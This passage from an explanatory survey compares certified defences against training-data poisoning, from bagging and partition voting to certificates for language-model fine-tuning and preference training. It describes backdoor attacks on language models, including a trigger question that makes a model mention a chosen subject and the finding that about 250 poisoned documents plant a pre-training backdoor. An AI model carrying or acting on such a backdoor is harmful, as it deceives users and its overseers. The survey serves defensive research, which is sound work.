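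With bagging, underestimating the amount of poison can leave the defender with no certificate. Suppose the defender draws the largest samples that can certify any prediction against 0.2% poison. If the attacker has poisoned 1% of the data, only 3% of those samples are clean, and no vote can certify a prediction against that much poison. Preparing for 1% requires much smaller samples, which lower accuracy even if no attack comes.

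Researchers also tune these settings to the attack, as Rose and Oprea did when they changed the sample size and noise for backdoors. Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracies for test images using the best noise level at each radius, so no single system achieves them all. A defender has to choose one setting before knowing the size of the attack, and gets only that setting's accuracy.

Choosing the setting can also weaken the guarantee slightly. If a defender trains ensembles at several noise levels on possibly poisoned data and keeps the one that does best on trusted test images, the poison may have influenced the choice. The certificate still shows that clean data would have given the same prediction at that noise level, but with clean data the defender might have chosen another level and got a different prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a similar problem with λ. A defender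 can avoid it by fixing the settings in advance or choosing them on a separate, trusted dataset.

These assumptions are easier to check than those behind a filter. A defender can compare a limit of "at most 100 altered examples" with access logs or the cost of a user account. A nearest-neighbour filter relies on poisoned examples not clustering, which nobody can verify without already knowing which examples are poisoned. Still, smoothing gives no warning when an attacker exceeds the limit.

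A defender can combine a filter with bagging by filtering each sample after it is drawn. The proof for bagging works with any base learner, including one that filters its sample before training, so the certificate still holds if the filter fails against a new attack. If the defender instead filters the whole dataset before drawing the samples, a few poisoned examples could change which genuine ones the filter discards. The filtered clean and poisoned datasets might then differ in many more examples than the attacker touched, and the certificate would have to cover them all.

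## Do other certified defences do better, and do any reach language models?

Bagging draws its samples at random, so its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi removed this randomness with Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which divides the training set into fixed groups that don't overlap. The defender trains one model on each group and takes a vote.

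### Fixed groups instead of random samples

A hash of each example's content decides its group, so adding or deleting one example affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two votes. A lead of g votes therefore survives any fewer than g/2 changes. An altered example can count as two changes, because its new content may put it in a different group. *Run-Off Election* (2023) notes, in contrasting partition defences with bagging, that the certificate holds with certainty if training is deterministic.

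Suppose the defender splits 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100 and trains a model on each. If all the models agree on a prediction, it is certified against 249 insertions or deletions. Bagging with samples of 100 can certify about 345, even though each example is used to train the same share of models in both cases. With fixed groups, an attacker can put every poisoned example in a different group, but some random samples contain two or more poisoned examples, so the same number of poisoned examples affects fewer models.

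Partitioning the data into fixed groups also means that doubling the number of models halves the data each one gets. Bagging avoids this because the defender can train another thousand models on samples of the same size.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the data into smaller groups and trained each model on several of them. Each poisoned example still reaches the same share of the models, but two poisoned examples can now reach some of the same models, and the certificate accounts for this. The method requires more models, but it raised the share of certified test images by up to 3 percentage points on MNIST, 4 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

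*Run-Off Election* instead changes how the votes are counted. After the first vote, every model votes again between the top two labels, so models that first voted for another label still count toward the result.

### How much poison could any defence tolerate?

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a limit on all such defences. If a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, then no defence using N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. They proved this in several special cases.

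A simple case shows why the limit is plausible. Suppose only one example in n contains the information needed for a certain prediction. A learner then needs about n examples to have a good chance of seeing it once. A dataset of N examples contains about N/n of these informative examples, and an attacker who overwrites them all erases the information.

With 50,000 examples and a learner that needs 100, the limit is on the order of 500 poisoned examples. Partitioning can already certify 249, so if the conjecture is right, better voting can improve on this by little more than a constant factor. Learners that need less data would help more. Wang, Levine and Feizi doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs by improving the data augmentation of the individual models.

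The conjecture concerns attackers who can replace examples with anything. If an attacker can only change examples slightly, adding noise may let a defender certify more, as it did for Rose and Oprea.

### Limiting each example's influence

Wang, Levine and Feizi point out that poisoning defences and privacy methods can both aim for a model that hardly depends on any single training example. Differential privacy makes this precise. In its simplest form, it guarantees that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Changing k examples multiplies it by at most e^(kε).

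Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used differential privacy to bound the effect of poisoning. If the privacy parameter ε is 0.1 and the expected error on clean data is 5%, ten poisoned examples can raise the expected error to at most 13.6%. With 30 poisoned examples, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

The same reasoning gives certificates for single predictions. If 5% of training runs produce a label that differs from the majority, 23 poisoned examples cannot raise that share to half. This is a form of randomized smoothing with the noise inside the training procedure, and the defender still has to train many models to measure that share.

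Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues borrowed their gradient capping and noise from DP-SGD, the usual private training method. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used DP-SGD to certify single predictions and reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena and colleagues found an error in the 2023 proof. If one example can shift the sum of the gradients by at most 1, then r examples can shift it by up to r, but the proof kept the limit at 1. Correcting this effectively divides the noise by r, so the published radii are too large.

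Saxena and colleagues derived tighter bounds from the hockey-stick divergences that Rose and Oprea also used, combining them numerically over the thousands of steps in a training run. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch contained about 128 of the 50,000 images, and the noise was three times the gradient cap. They found that each step then behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise, which makes the radius easy to estimate:

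- An added example enters a batch with probability 0.00256, so on average it shifts a step by 0.00256/3, or 0.00085 standard deviations of the noise.
- Eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps, and the evidence grows with the square root of that number, to about 0.048 standard deviations.
- The gradients of r poisoned examples can all point the same way, so together they contribute up to 0.048r.

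A unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies a prediction against a shift of 2.46 standard deviations, or about 51 poisoned examples. A 90–10 vote certifies it against about 26. DPA with 100 groups, which Saxena and colleagues used for comparison, can certify against at most 49, but needs only 100 models. Private training lets each model learn from the whole dataset, but the noise it adds makes learning harder. In these experiments, both methods started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

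Differential privacy makes it easier to combine defences. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) stated that partition methods cannot handle backdoors, because the attacker also changes the test input. Saxena and colleagues showed that adding noise to the test input solves this. Suppose 50 of 500 groups contain poison, and the trigger is half as large as the standard deviation of the test noise. The attacker controls 10% of the models, and the trigger can shift the votes of the rest by at most 0.20. The total shift is at most 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28, so a lead of more than twice that, 0.56, is safe. The noise also brings back a small chance of error.

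### Bounding the training run directly

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) train a single model instead of taking a vote. They calculate a range for each parameter that contains every value it could have reached under any allowed attack. They certify a prediction if every parameter setting within these ranges gives the same label.

Suppose a model trains with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 1,000 examples. Clipping keeps each example's gradient for one parameter between −1 and 1, and the attacker controls ten examples in the batch. Changing those ten gradients from 1 to −1 moves the average gradient by 0.02 and the parameter by 0.002. At the next step, the parameters are already uncertain, so even clean examples have a range of possible gradients. The uncertainty therefore tends to grow as training continues.

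Training with this calculation usually takes less than twice as long, but the bounds are loose because it assumes the worst case for each parameter separately. The poisoned examples that do the most damage to one parameter are unlikely to be the worst for all the others. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data, and that wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees.

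In the MNIST experiment with flipped labels, each image was first reduced to 32 numbers. The new bounds certified more than the label smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues when few labels were flipped, but DPA certified more in every case. The DPA results required 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while the new bounds took a few seconds.

For larger networks, they pre-trained the model on data assumed to be clean and certified only the fine-tuning of its last layers. One test used retinal scans and a network with two convolutional layers. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 from a new and possibly poisoned class. Altering about 500 of them by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel was enough to push the certified accuracy below that of the model before fine-tuning, so the defender could no longer prove that the new data helped.

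Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues remove the looseness in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), but their method needs much more computation. They write the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimization problem, in which a variable for each training example is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise. Any solution the solver finds is a real attack, so it gives a lower limit on the worst possible damage. The solver also proves an upper limit that no attack can exceed. When the two limits are equal, they give the worst possible damage exactly.

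In the earlier paper's test of a model with ten parameters, 128 training examples and one flipped label, the simple ranges had a total width of 340 and took two seconds to compute, while the exact ranges had a total width of 15 and took 54 minutes. With only one flip, the researchers could check the result by retraining the model 128 times, once for each label. Retraining for every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of flips grows, since there are 1.2 billion ways to flip six labels out of 100.

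The exact method has so far handled only linear models with 80 to 320 training examples. With 100 examples, it proved the exact worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it still gave a valid upper limit on the damage. The looser methods certified nothing on these small datasets.

### Why text is harder

Gaussian noise doesn't apply naturally to text. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Adding 0.3 to a token's number doesn't produce a slightly different word. The defender could instead add noise to the vectors that represent words inside the model, but the certificate would then cover distances between vectors, and replacing one word can move a vector a long way.

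The defender could instead replace tokens at random, as in the defence against label flipping. With 50,000 possible tokens, the noise almost never produces the attacker's token by chance, so it helps only when it overwrites the position the attacker changed. If the noise replaces each token with probability q, it overwrites all s changed tokens with probability qˢ. Even when the vote is unanimous, certification is possible only if this probability is above one half. Certifying one changed token therefore means replacing more than half of the training text, and certifying ten means replacing about 93%, which would leave little to learn from.

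The next obstacle is the compute needed for training. With noise alone, the defender would have to train a thousand or more models on the entire dataset. Partitioning the data avoids this, because 500 models that each train on a five-hundredth of it process about as much text in total as one ordinary model. But each model learns from very little data, and the defender has to run all 500 to produce an answer.

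Voting also fails for long answers. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Models that agree on the substance will usually word it differently, so no answer gets many votes. Voting on one token at a time avoids this, but each token depends on those before it, so a certificate for the tenth token no longer applies if the attacker can change the third.

### Certificates for generated text

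Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, found little earlier work on certifying text generation against poisoning. The closest methods certified text classifiers. Ghitu and Wicker extend DPA by having the models vote on each token and adding the winner to the text before the next vote. If no attack of a given size can change the first token, the second vote starts from the same text, and so on. The certified budget for a passage is therefore the smallest certified budget of any token in it.

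They distinguish *stability*, a guarantee that the attacker cannot change the output at all, from *validity*, a guarantee that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Their new algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), certifies validity.

Suppose 20 models vote on the next word of a command, with ten for "save", nine for "store" and one for "delete". A single poisoned example can change the result from "save" to "store", so stability fails after one. To make "delete" win, the attacker must take votes from both leading words. Six changed votes give "delete" seven, but the other 13 are split between "save" and "store", so one of them still has at least seven. The attacker therefore needs seven poisoned examples, each in a different model's group. TPA calculates this number by taking votes from the leader until it is level with the second choice, then from both, and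 so on.

In the largest test, an AI agent had to choose among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters, on each group. They counted a call to any valid tool other than the correct one as harmful. The median certified budget was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is about the most that 500 models can certify.

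The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Some of the wrong calls may also have had large budgets. The certificates also assume that the original model, which all 500 copies share, was not poisoned. This shared starting point probably explains some of the agreement, since copies that had learned nothing from their own data would also agree.

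Training all the models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but running them one after another took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Enough processors running in parallel could bring that back to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses up to six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median budget to 163.

### Preference data

Ghitu and Wicker also certified *preference training*, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. They tested three models with one to four billion parameters, using Anthropic's public dataset on helpful and harmless answers. For each model, they split the data into 20 groups and trained a separate copy on each. With 20 copies, a stability certificate can cover at most nine poisoned examples, however large the dataset. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the first token of the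 answer was certified against nine poisoned examples.

| | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot change (DPA) | 46 | 10 | 23 |
| Cannot change (DPA with a run-off) | 62 | 42 | 54 |
| Cannot become the harmful token (TPA) | 55 | 26 | 39 |
| Cannot become the harmful token (TPA, collective) | 99 | 96 | 93 |

The stability guarantees covered only the start of an answer. On average, the run-off method certified about the first eight tokens against one poisoned example, and about one token against nine poisoned examples.

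The paper's headline result of over 90% comes from the last row. A collective certificate covers a batch of 100 prompts at once, and the attacker has to use the same poisoned data against all of them. This can strengthen the guarantee because the best groups to poison for one prompt may not be the best ones for another.

Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the row above. By TPA's count, seven poisoned examples were enough to force the harmful token on about a third of Gemma's prompts. An attacker who controls almost any nine of the 20 models should succeed on most of those prompts. For instance, if 13 models choose the safe token and none choose the harmful one, a random nine include about six of the 13, which gives the attacker nine votes against seven. The collective figure should therefore be well below 96%.

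The published optimization problem may explain the discrepancy. It prevents the attacker from changing any model that doesn't already vote for the harmful token, which is the reverse of what the accompanying proof describes. If the code does the same, the collective figures are too high.

The formula printed for TPA also seems to contain an error. For a vote of 11 to 9, it gives a budget of at least nine, although two changed votes are enough to reverse the result. It appears to return the harmful token's final number of votes instead of the number the attacker has to change. This should matter little for the median tool call, where nearly all the models agreed.

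Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, is substantially more secure than preference training. Their fine-tuning results, on tool calls, came closer to their ceiling. But the fine-tuning test involved choosing among 150 tools and used 500 groups, while the preference-training test involved open-ended conversation and used only 20. A fair test would use both training methods on the same task with the same number of groups.

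They also tested the 20-model ensembles against a real backdoor attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data. The attack aimed to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, when triggered by the question "What do you think?" In the worst case, the ensemble reduced the attack's success from 49% to 6%. No certificate covers this result, because poisoning on that scale would reach every group. Each model in the ensemble trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, which may have prevented much of the backdoor from forming. Testing a single model after 250 steps would show how much the vote contributed.

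### What 250 documents would require

All these language-model certificates cover fine-tuning or preference data and assume the original model is clean. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) attacked *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

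Draganov and colleagues had found that their attack on fine-tuning depended instead on the poisoned share of the data. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, collecting more clean text does not weaken the attack.

A partition defence can certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents only if the winner leads by at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. If the winner's lead were only half the total votes, the defender would need 1,002 models. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text 501 ways leaves about 520 million tokens per model, which would suit a model with 26 million parameters at the same ratio of text to parameters.

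If the lethal dose conjecture is right, a better voting scheme would probably not help much. A language model that needs at least a hundredth of its training text to do a task well could tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned documents on that task, however large the collection. Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed the conjecture for classifiers, so applying it to generated text is speculative. The limit would also be higher for simple behaviour that a model can learn from much less text, such as not answering in gibberish.
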